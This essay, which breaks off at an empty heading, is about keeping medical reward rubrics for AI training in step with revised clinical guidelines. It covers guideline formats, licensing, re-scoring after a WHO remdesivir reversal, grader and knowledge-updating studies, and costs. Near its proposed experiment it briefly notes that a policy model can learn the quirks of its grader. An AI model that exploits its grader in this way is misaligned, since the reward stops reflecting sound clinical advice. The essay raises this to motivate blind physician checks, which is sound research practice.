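HL7, an organisation that sets standards for exchanging health data, has a more general standard called FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), which gives hospital systems a common format for things like prescriptions and test results. FHIR also has a format for clinical rules, PlanDefinition, with fields for an identifier, a version and the period in which the rule is in effect. Another format, Evidence, describes research findings.

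HL7's Clinical Guidelines specification uses FHIR to turn recommendations into rules that a computer can run. According to an HL7 checklist, staff at each hospital still have to choose a guideline, fit it to their own workflow, build the rules and alerts, and try them on test patients. They then run the rules on real patients before any clinician sees the results.

A reward developer could borrow the silent test by scoring answers with both the old and new criteria for a while and reviewing the differences before the new scores affect training. The rules themselves would be less useful, because they typically act on coded data, such as a diagnosis or a blood result, whereas a rubric has to judge free text. Someone would still need to write a criterion for what a good answer tells the patient.

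Cancer guidelines have been harder for software to read. NCCN's *Developer API*, an older page, lists drug and biomarker compendia in structured formats but offers the guidelines only as PDFs. On 1 December 2026, NCCN (2026) announced a tool set that delivers its recommendations to outside AI applications through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to data and tools. NCCN's staff create and check the structured data behind its online guidelines, and NCCN's new chat tool links each answer to the relevant place in the guideline.

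NCCN has 91 guidelines and changes something every week, according to its *Want to Stay Current on Latest in Cancer Prevention and Treatment?* (2026), which introduced a free weekly email listing the changes. The email could make it much easier to retrieve current cancer advice while grading, but the announcement does not mention superseded text or the dates of individual changes, which an audit would need. NCCN also sends daily notices called Flash Updates, although, according to its licence, these may leave out some changes. Either the email or the notices can prompt a check, but a developer who relied on them alone might miss a revision.

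*Extension of the PRISMA 2020 statement for living systematic reviews (PRISMA-LSR)* (Akl, Khabsa and colleagues, 2024) added four items to PRISMA 2020, the usual checklist for reporting a systematic review. Teams should report how their living mode works, what has changed in the methods, what has changed in the results, and who did what for each version. The extension also covers a status that keeps readers informed after the latest version comes out. Such a status would have helped readers of Cochrane's COVID-19 reviews.

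The item on methods matters because a review's result can change without a new trial, for example if the team stops including small studies. However, PRISMA is a checklist for people writing papers, so software would have to extract the changes from prose. A review also contains no recommendations to link to a criterion.

### Editorial changes and changes of substance

A new version often contains the same advice. NCCN requires approved materials to cite the latest version of a guideline even if the treatment algorithm has not changed. McFarlane and colleagues found that some NICE updates only reworded a recommendation for clarity. A developer who rewrote the rubrics after every such update would do a lot of unnecessary work.

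If the records are structured, a program can compare the old and new versions field by field:

| What differs | Kind of change | Criteria to review |
|---|---|---|
| Only wording or layout | usually editorial | none, but update the link to the source |
| Certainty | substance | those about what the evidence shows |
| Strength | substance | those about how firmly to advise |
| Population | substance | those about patients who have joined or left the group |
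| Action | substance | all those that reward or penalise the action |

The first row needs a person's judgement. In NICE's guidelines, "offer" signals a stronger recommendation than "consider", so changing one word can change a recommendation's strength. MAGICapp's *View and Compare Text Revisions* describes how authors can compare versions with the changes highlighted, but they still have to decide what each change means. The program should flag uncertain changes, because a false alarm takes a reviewer a few minutes, while a missed change leaves an outdated criterion in the reward.

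### Permission to train on a guideline

Software access to a guideline does not include the right to train on it. NCCN's *End User License Agreement* requires a separate written agreement before users may develop, test or train AI with NCCN content. Because the restriction covers testing, it applies to benchmarks as well as rewards. That text dates from 2025, and the December 2026 announcement does not give terms for the new tool set or mention training.

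The ASCO Post's *NCCN Guidelines to Be Integrated Into OpenEvidence's Medical AI Platform* reported that NCCN licensed its guidelines to OpenEvidence, the AI search service for doctors. OpenEvidence now uses them in its answers, with links to the source. Showing a recommendation to a doctor is a different use from computing a reward with it, so a developer should not assume that a licence for one covers the other.

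NICE requires written permission and a signed licence for any use of its content in AI, and charges a fee for international use. The NICE open licence, which covers many other uses within the UK, excludes AI and forbids changing the wording of individual recommendations. If an AI licence also forbade changing the wording, turning recommendations into rubric criteria could be awkward.

The position is less clear for MAGICapp. The platform allows non-commercial use of its software interface but requires a licence for commercial use. MAGIC's *Terms of Use* (2025) leave copyright with whoever wrote each guideline and do not mention AI training. A company would therefore need a licence from MAGIC and probably permission from the guideline's owner. It should also ask to keep superseded versions, because nobody can check an old score without the text it was based on.

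### Med Evidence Bench

The fullest example of criteria linked to versioned sources is Med Evidence Bench, a Chinese-language benchmark from *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026). It was built to test models, not to train them, but a reward could use the same kind of links.

The benchmark has 1,536 items, including 319 multiple-choice questions about guidelines and 852 short clinical scenarios that state the question. The other 365 present a real laboratory report, and the model must identify the problem. Physicians divided the expected answers into 6,411 criteria. Each criterion that makes a medical claim has a link to a passage of source text and a record of the document's version, the population, the region, the recommendation and the certainty of the evidence. The fields listed in the paper include the year of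 the document, but not the dates when a recommendation took effect or lapsed.

Fourteen clinicians from seven hospitals worked on the criteria, with help from an AI agent that audited them in a repeated cycle:

1. Physicians submit a case, its criteria and the evidence they have in mind.
2. The agent breaks the criteria into single claims and searches about 40,000 guidelines, consensus statements, standards and textbooks for supporting passages.
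3. It checks any calculations and compares the patient with the conditions in the source, such as age, units of measurement and country.
4. It marks each criterion as verified, lacking evidence, or linked to evidence that does not apply to the case.
5. Physicians review the findings, revise the criteria and submit them again until every link is complete.

The third step guards against the common mistake of citing a real guideline that does not fit the patient. The team also had to use the latest valid version of each document, unless it justified using an earlier one and confirmed that the differences did not affect the criterion. This rule applies the distinction between editorial and substantive changes to each criterion separately.

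A language model, gpt-oss-120b, then graded the answers. To check its grading, three senior physicians judged one model's answers to 159 of the laboratory items, which involved 1,296 criteria. The grader had a macro F1 of 93.0% against the physicians' majority vote, while individual physicians averaged 90.4% when compared with their colleagues. Agreement was lowest on whether an answer had correctly applied the evidence to the patient, at 84.8% for the grader and 80.1% for the physicians. Grading depends heavily on this kind of judgement when a panel changes the population for a recommendation, as WHO did with remdesivir.

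The grader performed well, but the team validated it only on applying a fixed criterion to laboratory cases, not on the 852 scenarios. The audit agent also ran on gpt-oss-120b, so a misreading of a source could in theory affect both the criterion and the grade, although physicians had to confirm every criterion.

Two features of the scoring would need care in a reward. The first is how it handles safety errors. For each item, the score is:

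$$S = \mathbb{1}[E = 0] \cdot \frac{P}{D}$$

Here $P$ is the points earned, $D$ the points available and $E$ the penalty for dangerous errors, so a single dangerous error reduces the score to zero. If a rubric still listed "recommends remdesivir in severe illness" as a dangerous error after September 2022, every answer that followed WHO's new advice would score zero.

Second, some criteria require the answer to name its source. The ten models tested earned on average 16.5% of the points for matching a case to evidence, compared with 36.6% for applying it, partly because the models had not been prompted to give sources. A criterion that requires a particular edition of a guideline becomes outdated whenever a new edition appears, even if the changes are only editorial and the advice is identical.

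Zhao and colleagues point out that their links can be used to find and re-audit the criteria affected by a revised guideline, but they have not yet tried this across successive versions.

### Tracing one change through the training data

The remdesivir case shows what such a re-audit would involve. Suppose a man asks whether his wife, who is in hospital with severe COVID-19, should receive remdesivir. A developer wrote the rubric for this question in 2021 and linked its criteria to WHO's recommendations:

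| Criterion | Weight | Linked to | After 16 September 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises against remdesivir | 1.0 | remdesivir-1, action | stale; replace with "suggests remdesivir" |
| Says that the choice depends on her circumstances | 0.5 | remdesivir-1, strength | survives, as the advice is still conditional |
| Recommends a corticosteroid | 1.0 | the corticosteroid recommendation | survives |
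| Tells him to talk to the hospital team | 0.5 | no recommendation | survives |

If the rubric also had a criterion about the trials' findings, the developer would need to check it against the panel's new evidence summary.

The developer also has to check other questions linked to the old recommendation. For a patient on a ventilator, the advice is still against the drug, so the criterion stays the same and only its link changes, to remdesivir-2. If a question mentions only "a hospital patient with COVID-19", its criterion needs rewriting, because the answer now depends on how ill the patient is.

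#### Stored scores

Suppose the developer has kept four answers to the man's question, all of which tell him to talk to the hospital team:

| Answer | On remdesivir | Says it depends | Recommends a corticosteroid | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | against | yes | yes | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| B | for | yes | yes | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| C | against | no | yes | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| D | for | no | no | 0.17 | 0.50 |

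All four totals are now invalid for training. If the developer saved the grader's decision on each criterion, three of the four decisions per answer are still valid, and the grader has to judge only the new criterion. A developer that saved only the totals has to grade everything again. The new decision can't be obtained by reversing the old one on remdesivir, because an answer that never mentioned the drug neither advised against it nor recommended it.

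The developer should keep the old scores and mark them as superseded. They were correct before 16 September 2022, and an auditor may need them to explain how an earlier model behaved.

#### Preference pairs

Some training methods use pairs of answers, with one marked as better. When the scores come from a rubric, the difference between answers $x$ and $y$ is:

$$r_x - r_y = \frac{\sum_j w_j (c_{xj} - c_{yj})}{\sum_j w_j}$$

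A criterion on which both answers get the same decision adds nothing to the difference. Two answers that give the same advice on remdesivir will therefore keep their order and their margin:

| Pair | Better before | Better after | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C (both against) | A by 0.17 | A by 0.17 | keep |
| B and D (both for) | B by 0.50 | B by 0.50 | keep |
| A and D | A by 0.83 | A by 0.17 | keep, with the smaller margin |
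| A and B | A by 0.33 | B by 0.33 | reverse |
| B and C | C by 0.17 | B by 0.50 | reverse |
| C and D | C by 0.67 | neither | drop |

Half of the pairs are still valid, and deleting every pair that mentions remdesivir would have discarded them. Reversing every pair in which the answers disagree about the drug would also have been a mistake, because A is still better than D.

This calculation needs a separate decision on each criterion. When physicians only choose the better of two answers, as they did for Lyu and colleagues, nobody can tell how much the advice on remdesivir influenced them. The developer would have to ask physicians to compare those answers again, at least where the two give different advice on the drug.

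Much of the disruption in this example arose because the rubric gave full marks for only one choice when the recommendation was conditional. If the rubric had accepted either choice with an explanation, A and B would have scored the same throughout and neither reversal would have occurred.

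## Do graders and trained models change when the guideline changes?

After a developer corrects a rubric, the grader has to apply the new text, even if it was trained on the old advice. Training on the new reward then has to change the policy model's answers. Researchers have tested parts of both steps, but no published experiment appears to have updated a reward after a real guideline revision and measured the policy model before and after.

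### Reading a revised recommendation

*Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces ChronoEvo, a benchmark of 1,709 real changes to recommendations from 275 guideline lineages, each a series of versions of the same guideline. GPT-5 extracted the changes, checked them against both versions in a separate pass and sorted them into 12 types, such as additions, replacements and dose changes.

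A model has to write the updated recommendation in each of the benchmark's three conditions. In the full-evidence condition, it receives the topic, the old recommendation and supporting passages from the new guideline. In the other two, it receives either the topic and the old recommendation or the topic alone. The main results come from the full-evidence condition, where a model can't fail simply because it has never seen the update.

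GPT-5 judged each answer on three points. An answer recognised the revision if it reflected the direction of the change, and was clinically correct if it was consistent with the new recommendation. To incorporate the revision fully, it had to include every clinically important part, such as the dose or the group of patients. The table shows six of the 14 models:

| Model | Recognised the revision | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated it |
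|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.0% | 83.0% | 63.2% |
| MedGemma-27B (a medical model) | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the 14 models, still missed part of the change more than a fifth of the time with the new text in its prompt. Larger models usually did better on all three measures, but the gap between recognising a revision and fully incorporating it hardly narrowed. The gap was 32.3 percentage points for Qwen3-4B and 30.8 for Qwen3-32B, and chance could explain the difference.

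In an analysis of Qwen3-4B's errors, the model recognised 94.5% of the changes in which a new recommendation replaced an old one, but fully incorporated only 41.1%. The 41.1% figure is rough, because there were just 73 replacements and the overall variation between the 12 types was not statistically significant.

The evidence is firmer on which guideline changes tend to leave outdated advice in answers. When a panel had changed the strength or certainty of a recommendation, 10.7% of answers kept outdated content, compared with 3.0% when it had added a new recommendation. After adjustment for factors such as text length, the odds were 4.4 times as high. Changes to the patient group had a similar effect. Part of the difference arises because there is little old advice to keep when a recommendation is entirely new. Developers should still check changes to strength, certainty or patient group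 especially carefully, because a small edit to the wording can alter which answers deserve credit.

Two surgeons then assessed 300 of the answers without seeing GPT-5's verdicts. They found that 92.3% recognised the revision, 52.0% incorporated it fully and 79.3% were clinically correct. Of the 144 answers that did not fully incorporate the revision, 61 were clinically wrong and the other 83 left something out but did not contradict the new guidance. The sample contained extra cases of some types of change, such as replacements, so these percentages don't describe the whole benchmark.

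Telling Qwen3-4B to put the new evidence first cut the share of its answers that kept outdated content from 5.9% to 4.3% and raised clinical correctness from 80.2% to 82.6%. The share that fully incorporated the new advice rose by only 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant.

### From answering to grading

ChronoEvo tests answering, not grading. Grading with a good rubric is probably easier than writing the whole recommendation, because the grader only has to decide whether an answer meets one criterion at a time. The study's only direct evidence on grading is the comparison between GPT-5 and the surgeons. They agreed on whether incorporation was full for 85.3% of the 300 answers, and GPT-5 was more lenient, passing 57.3% while the surgeons passed 52.0%. Those totals imply that GPT-5 passed 30 of the 144 answers the surgeons judged incomplete, or about a fifth, and failed 14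 of the 156 they judged complete.

The results bear more directly on software that writes rubrics from a guideline, because it has to turn new text into a correct statement of the advice. Leaving out an age limit, for example, affects the score of every answer to that question. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such a failure in a case about preventing strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat. The first round of rubrics, which a model wrote using a search engine, contained factual errors that could carry over into the training rewards. Later rounds corrected them without human help, but one case can't show how often that happens.

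The edition of the reference text a model receives also affects its answers. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput et al., 2026) compared snapshots of BMJ Best Practice, an online reference for clinicians, from December 2025 and September 2026. The researchers turned the substantive changes into 630 patient scenarios and tested seven Gemini models on them. Without any reference text, an average of 70.9% of answers followed the revised advice. Web search raised that average by 4.6 percentage points, and supplying the revised edition raised it by 15.0. When given the superseded edition instead, every model followed the revised advice less often than it did with no reference text.

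That is another reason to delete old editions from any collection that a grader searches. On a larger set of 3,200 general scenarios, every model also did better with a short excerpt than with the full article, which covers patients unlike the one in the question as well.

Bergamaschi and colleagues graded the answers with Gemini 3.8 Flash, also one of the seven models tested. It gave the same rating as physicians for 89.0% of 200 general cases, but the researchers say its grading of the revised advice still needs validation.

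### When the reference contradicts the grader

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested how language models grade when the reference answer changes, though not in medicine. They took questions from four general collections and replaced each correct reference answer with a wrong one. Thirteen models then had to judge answers strictly by the reference they were given. Half of the answers agreed with the wrong reference and half with the original.

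Many of the judges relied on their own knowledge instead of the reference. The worst errors came when a judge rejected an answer that matched the replacement reference. In a medical reward model, this error would deny credit to an answer that follows the new guideline.

Their accuracy figures also show what such a grader would do to a reward. Let $a$ be the share of answers matching the new reference that the grader accepts, and $b$ the share of answers matching the old one that it wrongly accepts. With equal numbers of both, accuracy $A$ is the average of $a$ and $1-b$, so:

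$$a - b = 2A - 1$$

For a criterion worth one point, $a - b$ is the average advantage in reward of an answer that follows the new reference. A perfect grader gives it an advantage of 1. At 0 the reward carries no information, and below 0 it favours the old answer. The table applies this formula to the accuracies on SciQ, a set of science questions on which most judges did worst:

| Judge | Accuracy, random replacement | Advantage of the new answer | Accuracy, plausible replacement | Advantage of the new answer |
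|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36.2% | −0.28 | 78.8% | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | 49.8% | 0.00 | 77.1% | 0.54 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 49.3% | −0.01 | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning first | 85.2% | 0.70 | 95.7% | 0.91 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 0.91 | 98.1% | 0.96 |

Some random replacements were absurd, and a person might hesitate to accept them too. Plausible replacements are closer to a revised guideline, and with these even the weaker judges favoured the new answer, though by a much reduced margin. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points of accuracy on any of the four collections. This suggests that a strong recent model would usually apply a reversed recommendation, but that a developer who uses a small grader to save money runs a real risk that it will not. *Task Matters* (2025) reaches a less optimistic conclusion about stronger models, but its check of grading covered only 50 examples.

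The errors almost disappeared when the replacement was the answer the judge would have given. They were also milder for facts that change quickly than for facts that never change. If the same holds in medicine, graders will make few errors on advice about a drug that appeared last year, and errors will be more likely on reversals of long-standing practice, such as the use of compression stockings after a stroke.

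Changing the prompt helped only partly. With random replacements on SciQ, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 48.7 points under the standard prompt and by 34.1 points when the prompt included a firmer instruction to follow the reference. Asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2 points, although the same request helped with plausible replacements.

A developer can run a version of this test before each refresh, using the revised criterion, a few dozen answers that give the old advice, and a few dozen that give the new advice. If the grader doesn't clearly favour the new advice, training on its scores will be useless or harmful.

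### How much old advice models contain

The policy model's outdated behavior comes partly from its earlier rewards and partly from the text it was trained on. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) measured the effect of the text using questions drawn from Cochrane reviews published between 2000 and January 2024. A language model turned each review's objective into a question and its conclusion into one of three verdicts: supported, refuted or not enough information. The review had at least two versions for 1,535 questions, and the verdict had changed for 512 of these. Two annotators checked all 512 by hand.

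In 2011, for example, the evidence in one review did not show whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. By 2019, a newer version had found that they may reduce the risk, though perhaps only slightly.

Eight models answering from memory gave the outdated verdict in between 32.0% (OLMo 2) and 40.6% (DeepSeek-V3) of cases. A model guessing at random among three verdicts would pick the outdated one a third of the time, so these figures are less bad than they sound. Comparing how well the models matched the old and new verdicts is more informative. Six of the eight matched the old verdicts better, but most of the differences were small, and Llama 3.3 clearly did better on the new ones.

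Vladika and colleagues also searched OLMo 2's public training data. The titles of older reviews appeared more often than those of recent ones, since other writers have had longer to cite them. This could explain why old conclusions persist even when the newer review is in the data.

A later study, *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026), separates outdated knowledge from guessing more cleanly. It collected 3,411 series of guideline versions and used 721 multiple-choice questions about differences between versions. Each question has one current answer, one outdated answer, two answers that were never right and an "I don't know" option. GPT-5 chose the current answer 70.7% of the time, the outdated one 15.1% and the two false ones together only 2.9%. If its errors had been random guesses, the false answers together would have been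 twice as common as the outdated one, but the outdated one was about five times as common as the false answers.

Scores fell gradually for more recent guidelines and did not drop sharply at a model's training cutoff. A developer therefore can't assume that a model knows every guideline published before its cutoff.

Guan and colleagues also asked models what earlier guidelines had recommended. The models were only 25% to 54% as accurate on these questions as on current ones. Search tools raised accuracy on the earlier guidelines by 2 to 14 points, but the best result was only 52%. In another test, the researchers asked whether a statement agreed with the guideline in force in each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5's answers switched at the right year in only 3.6% of cases. An auditor rescoring an old answer by the standard of its day should therefore give the grader the guideline text from that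 time rather than rely on the grader's memory.

### Training on new advice

Ordinary training on examples can update a model. In *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-4B whether each of a set of current cancer recommendations from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network was correct. When the model rejected a recommendation, they recorded what it would have advised instead and how the two differed. Another model turned these contrasts into exercises in four formats, and Qwen3-4B then trained on worked answers, without any reward.

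The most effective format was extended matching, in which several similar patients share one list of possible answers and the model has to match each patient to the right one. The researchers tested the results on 1,992 cancer-staging cases and on HealthBench Professional, which here served to show whether the model had lost broader medical ability:

| Method | Correct stage | Correct stage and reasoning | HealthBench Professional |
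|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 57.6% | 50.7% | 0.247 |
| Extended matching | 64.8% | 59.6% | 0.263 |
| Short answers | 62.7% | 52.1% | 0.253 |
| Multiple selection | 61.7% | 55.1% | 0.243 |
| Fill in the blank | 61.5% | 50.9% | 0.237 |
| Retrieved text, no training | 59.6% | 47.2% | 0.177 |
| Knowledge editing (RECIPE) | 63.8% | 49.2% | 0.099 |

After knowledge editing, which aims to change individual facts without retraining the whole model, the model's HealthBench score fell by more than half. The edit looks successful if one checks only the stage, and a test limited to the updated facts would miss this kind of damage.

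The experiment inadvertently tested the effect of outdated criteria because it used an older benchmark, MedGUIDE. Experts found that 92.2% of the benchmark's liver cancer questions still matched the current guideline, but only 43.8% of its lung cancer questions did. After training with extended matching, the model's liver cancer score rose from 63.1% to 82.1%, while its lung cancer score fell from 32.7% to 23.2%. Every updated model scored below the original on lung cancer. The outdated answer key probably caused these lower scores, because all four training formats improved the models' staging of lung cancer on the current cases. A reward based on the same key would have trained the models to abandon the new advice.

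Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*, came closer to training on a revised reward. They took 195 recommendations from current HIV and diabetes guidelines and wrote an "outdated" counterpart for each. Three small models then trained by direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of responses without a separate reward model. For each pair, the training reduces this quantity:

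$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_l)}\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the response that endorses the current advice and $y_l$ is the one that endorses the outdated advice. $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ are the probabilities the model assigns to a response before and after training. The function $\sigma$ converts the difference to a number between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the training responds to that difference. The quantity shrinks as $y_w$ becomes more likely relative to $y_l$.

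Training continued until the models got every pair right. The researchers then tested them on new scenarios and counted how often a model contradicted itself by endorsing both versions of a recommendation. Of the recommendations for which Llama-3-8B endorsed at least one version, it endorsed both in 45% of cases before training and 43% after. Supplying the current text without training raised the figure to 70%, while combining the text with training lowered it to 26%.

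A model can memorise an update perfectly and barely apply it to patients. But the experiment doesn't show what effect a real revision would have, because no panel had issued the outdated versions. In some cases, the training may have repeated what the models had already learned. Wu and colleagues also don't report testing whether the training worsened the models' answers on recommendations outside the 195.

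Outside medicine, *Supersede* (Patel, 2026) rewarded a small model for using the latest version of a changed fact. This raised the model's accuracy from 9.0% to 16.7% in a single run, but it trained the model to keep its notes current, not to replace what it had learned before.

#### Why a correct reward may not be enough

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the model already produces. If a share $s$ of its answers give the new advice, the chance that a group of $n$ answers includes at least one of them is:

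$$1 - (1 - s)^n$$

Gunjal and colleagues used groups of 16 answers. If 5% of answers give the new advice, 56% of groups will contain at least one that does. The share falls to 15% if 1% of answers give it, and to under 2% if 0.1% do. The other groups contain no correct answer for the revised criterion to reward.

Reversals should therefore be easier to train than new treatments. A model that usually recommends compression stockings will probably advise against them sometimes, but it will almost never name a drug that was missing from its training data. For a new drug, the developer could train on written examples first, or put the new guideline in the prompt until the right answers become common.

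Reinforcement learning may protect the rest of the model's knowledge better than training on examples does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that it preserved more of the model's earlier abilities when the two methods did similarly well on the new task. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports the same pattern across several models and tasks. However, the earlier abilities in both studies were worth keeping, whereas a guideline revision requires the model to lose one piece of old knowledge and keep everything around it.

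### The missing experiment

An experiment to answer this question would start with real revisions published after the policy model's training data ends, so that the data can't contain the new advice. The 2026 changes to BMJ Best Practice would suit a model whose data ends in 2025. The researchers would keep only revisions where the model usually gives the old advice, because otherwise training would have no old answer to replace.

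For each revision, clinicians would write an old rubric, a new rubric and a few dozen questions about different patients, half for training and half for testing. ChronoEvo has separate training and test sets, but it divides revisions between them by guideline. That split suits a test of whether a model has become better at reading revisions in general. It would not work here, because training on changes to a diabetes guideline cannot teach a model the dose of a new cancer drug.

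Next, the researchers would check whether the grader agreed with physicians, who would mark a sample of old-advice and new-advice answers using the new rubrics. Without this check, the researchers could not tell whether a failure came from the grading or the training.

The policy model would then train on the old rubrics until it gave the old advice reliably. The researchers would make five copies and treat each one differently:

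| Copy | What happens to it | What it helps to show |
|---|---|---|
| Refreshed | trains on the new rubrics | the effect of the revised reward |
| Not refreshed | trains for equally long on the old rubrics | how far answers drift with more training |
| Reworded | trains on old rubrics with new wording and the same advice | whether editorial changes alone disturb the model |
| Text only | gets the new guideline in its prompt and no training | whether retraining is necessary |
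| Examples | trains on written answers that give the new advice | whether a reward works better than examples |

The main result would be the change in the share of test answers that give the new advice, $N$, compared with the copy that was not refreshed:

$$\text{effect} = (N_{\text{after}} - N_{\text{before}})_{\text{refreshed}} - (N_{\text{after}} - N_{\text{before}})_{\text{not refreshed}}$$

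If the share rose from 10% to 70% in the refreshed copy and from 10% to 15% in the other, the effect would be 55 percentage points. Answers that keep some of the old advice need a separate count, since in ChronoEvo they were more common after changes in strength or population than after additions. All models except the text-only copy should answer without the guideline in the prompt. Physicians who don't know which copy wrote each answer should mark at least a sample, because a policy model can learn the quirks of the grader that trained it.

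#### Testing for damage

The experiment also has to show that unchanged advice survives. *Retaining by Doing* provides a suitable measure, the average loss of accuracy over $M$ tasks that the training did not target:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left(A_{j,\text{before}} - A_{j,\text{after}}\right)$$

Here $A_j$ is the model's accuracy on task $j$. The researchers should calculate $\Delta$ separately for three groups of questions and subtract the loss in the copy that was not refreshed. The most sensitive group covers advice closely related to the revised recommendation. For example, when WHO began to recommend remdesivir for severe COVID-19, it still advised against the drug for critically ill patients, and a model could easily start recommending it for them too. The other two groups would cover unrelated recommendations and general medical conversations. Experts would have to confirm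 that every answer key is current, or the test would count successful updates as damage, as in the lung cancer problem.

Ruling out a small loss in accuracy takes many questions. Suppose that 10% of answers change between right and wrong after the refresh, about equally in both directions. With 1,000 independent questions, the standard error of the difference is about $\sqrt{0.10/1000}$, or 1 percentage point, so the researchers could exclude a loss of more than about 2 points. With 100 questions, they could not exclude a loss of 6 points.

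Each comparison needs several training runs, because a single run can succeed or fail by luck. At least some runs should continue through a second revision of the same advice. The advice on remdesivir for severe COVID-19 reversed twice between 2020 and 2022, so a model in regular use would have had to change its answer twice.

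## What does it cost to keep a medical reward current?

Refreshing a medical reward takes up to four kinds of work. Researchers and panels produce the living evidence, and clinicians revise and check the rubrics. Developers retrain the reward model, if there is one, and then retrain and retest the policy model. Several teams have published the hours and staff that living evidence takes, but figures for the training are scarce.

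### Producing the living evidence

Millard, Synnot and colleagues (2019), in *Feasibility and acceptability of living systematic reviews*, asked six teams piloting living reviews to record their time each month. Authors spent between 5 minutes and 32 hours a month on a review. The information specialists who supported the Cochrane reviews spent between 30 minutes and 6 hours, and the managing editors at most 3.5 hours. These figures mostly reflect time spent watching for new studies, because only one of the six reviews was formally republished during the pilot.

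Monitoring for new studies is a large part of the work, even for a team that does update its review. *Optimizing process and methods for a living systematic review* (Butler, Hartmann-Boyce et al., 2024) describes a Cochrane review of e-cigarettes for quitting smoking that had 30 monthly searches and three full updates. Each month, two people independently screened the new records within a week. They extracted data from any new study, whether or not it triggered an update. A core team of three met weekly and aimed to publish an update within three months of the search that triggered it.

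The workload can also outgrow the team. In *How to update a living systematic review and keep it alive*, Heron, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues (2023) describe how this happened with their own review of asymptomatic COVID-19 infections. Their March 2020 search returned 89 records, and their February 2021 search, the first in nearly eight months, returned 4,213. This overwhelmed the core team of seven, who recruited 20 volunteers with experience of systematic reviews. Each volunteer agreed to work at least three hours a month, for a total of at least 60 hours a month, but the core team had to train them and check their work.

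That review was especially laborious because it relied on observational studies, which are harder to search for than randomised trials. Teams producing living reviews also duplicated some of each other's work. Heron and colleagues found 97 living reviews of COVID-19, including four on the accuracy of rapid antigen tests. Only 34 of the 97 had ever been updated.

A guideline covers more questions than a review, but screening abstracts for one can take surprisingly little time. The Australian stroke guideline covers 96 clinical topics. *Feasibility of national living guideline methods* (Hill, English and colleagues, 2022) reports that its team screens about 350 abstracts a month in an average of 16 hours, or less than three minutes per abstract. *What could health technology assessment learn from living clinical practice guidelines?* says the stroke searches run every three months rather than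 monthly. Switching from monthly to three-monthly searches would save some effort but add about a month to the average time before a search finds a new study.

Screening is only the first step in updating a living guideline. *Is it possible to make 'living' guidelines?* (Wiles, Hibbert and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of people who develop the stroke guideline. Of 41 developers, 23 said that the living process had increased their workload, and four said it had decreased because each update was smaller. Developers also wanted the work to be more predictable, which is difficult when it depends on what other researchers publish. Only about a third of those invited answered the survey, so the proportions are rough.

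The Australian COVID-19 Taskforce shows how much work a rapidly updated guideline takes. *The Australian living guidelines for the clinical care of people with COVID-19* (Turner, Elliott and colleagues, 2022) audited its first five months. By late August 2020, the Taskforce had the equivalent of 11 full-time staff, and 207 people were contributing in some way. It had screened 4,091 records, held 89 panel meetings and made 66 recommendations. Adding up the staffing figures over those 22 weeks gives about 225 weeks of full-time work, or 3.4 weeks per recommendation.

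That average includes the cost of setting up the organisation and revising the guideline every week, so it overstates the cost of one more recommendation. But it leaves out the unpaid time of the clinicians on the panels. White and colleagues report more than 250 volunteers after two years.

A company that trains a medical model pays little of this cost directly. Governments, charities and volunteers bear most of it, and the company may need to pay only for a licence, but it depends on their continued support. The group behind an Australian and New Zealand guideline on high blood pressure in pregnancy expected some of its advice to need updating within two years and wanted to use living methods. *Developing the Society of Obstetric Medicine Australia and New Zealand (SOMANZ) Hypertension in Pregnancy Guideline 2023* explains that the group lacked sustained funding for the software and specialist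 staff.

### Revising and checking the rubrics

Writing medical rubrics from scratch is expensive. According to *Health-SCORE*, HealthBench took 262 physicians 11 months. *Health-SCORE* presents 29 general criteria as a cheaper alternative, which two experts validated over several weeks. They checked 500 of the matches between HealthBench's criteria and the general ones and found 95% correct.

The comparison makes the cheaper method look better than it is, because the two experts were sorting criteria that the 262 physicians had already written. The general criteria also leave out most of the content that goes out of date. For example, one requires only that an answer follow the latest guidelines for the condition.

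Revising specific criteria takes much less time than writing them if each one has a link to its recommendation. For a rough estimate, suppose a reward covers 200 drug recommendations with 20 criteria each. NICE updated or withdrew its COVID-19 drug recommendations at a rate of 0.00194 per recommendation per day, according to McFarlane and colleagues. At that rate, about 35 of the 200 would change in 90 days, affecting 700 criteria. If a clinician needs three minutes to check each criterion, checking those 700 would take 35 hours. Without links, the clinician would have to check all 4,000, which would take 200 hours.

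The three-minute figure is a guess, and a second reviewer would double both totals. Somebody also has to write the new criteria and test whether the grader applies them. Even so, the work needs only a few clinicians each quarter rather than hundreds.

### Retraining and retesting

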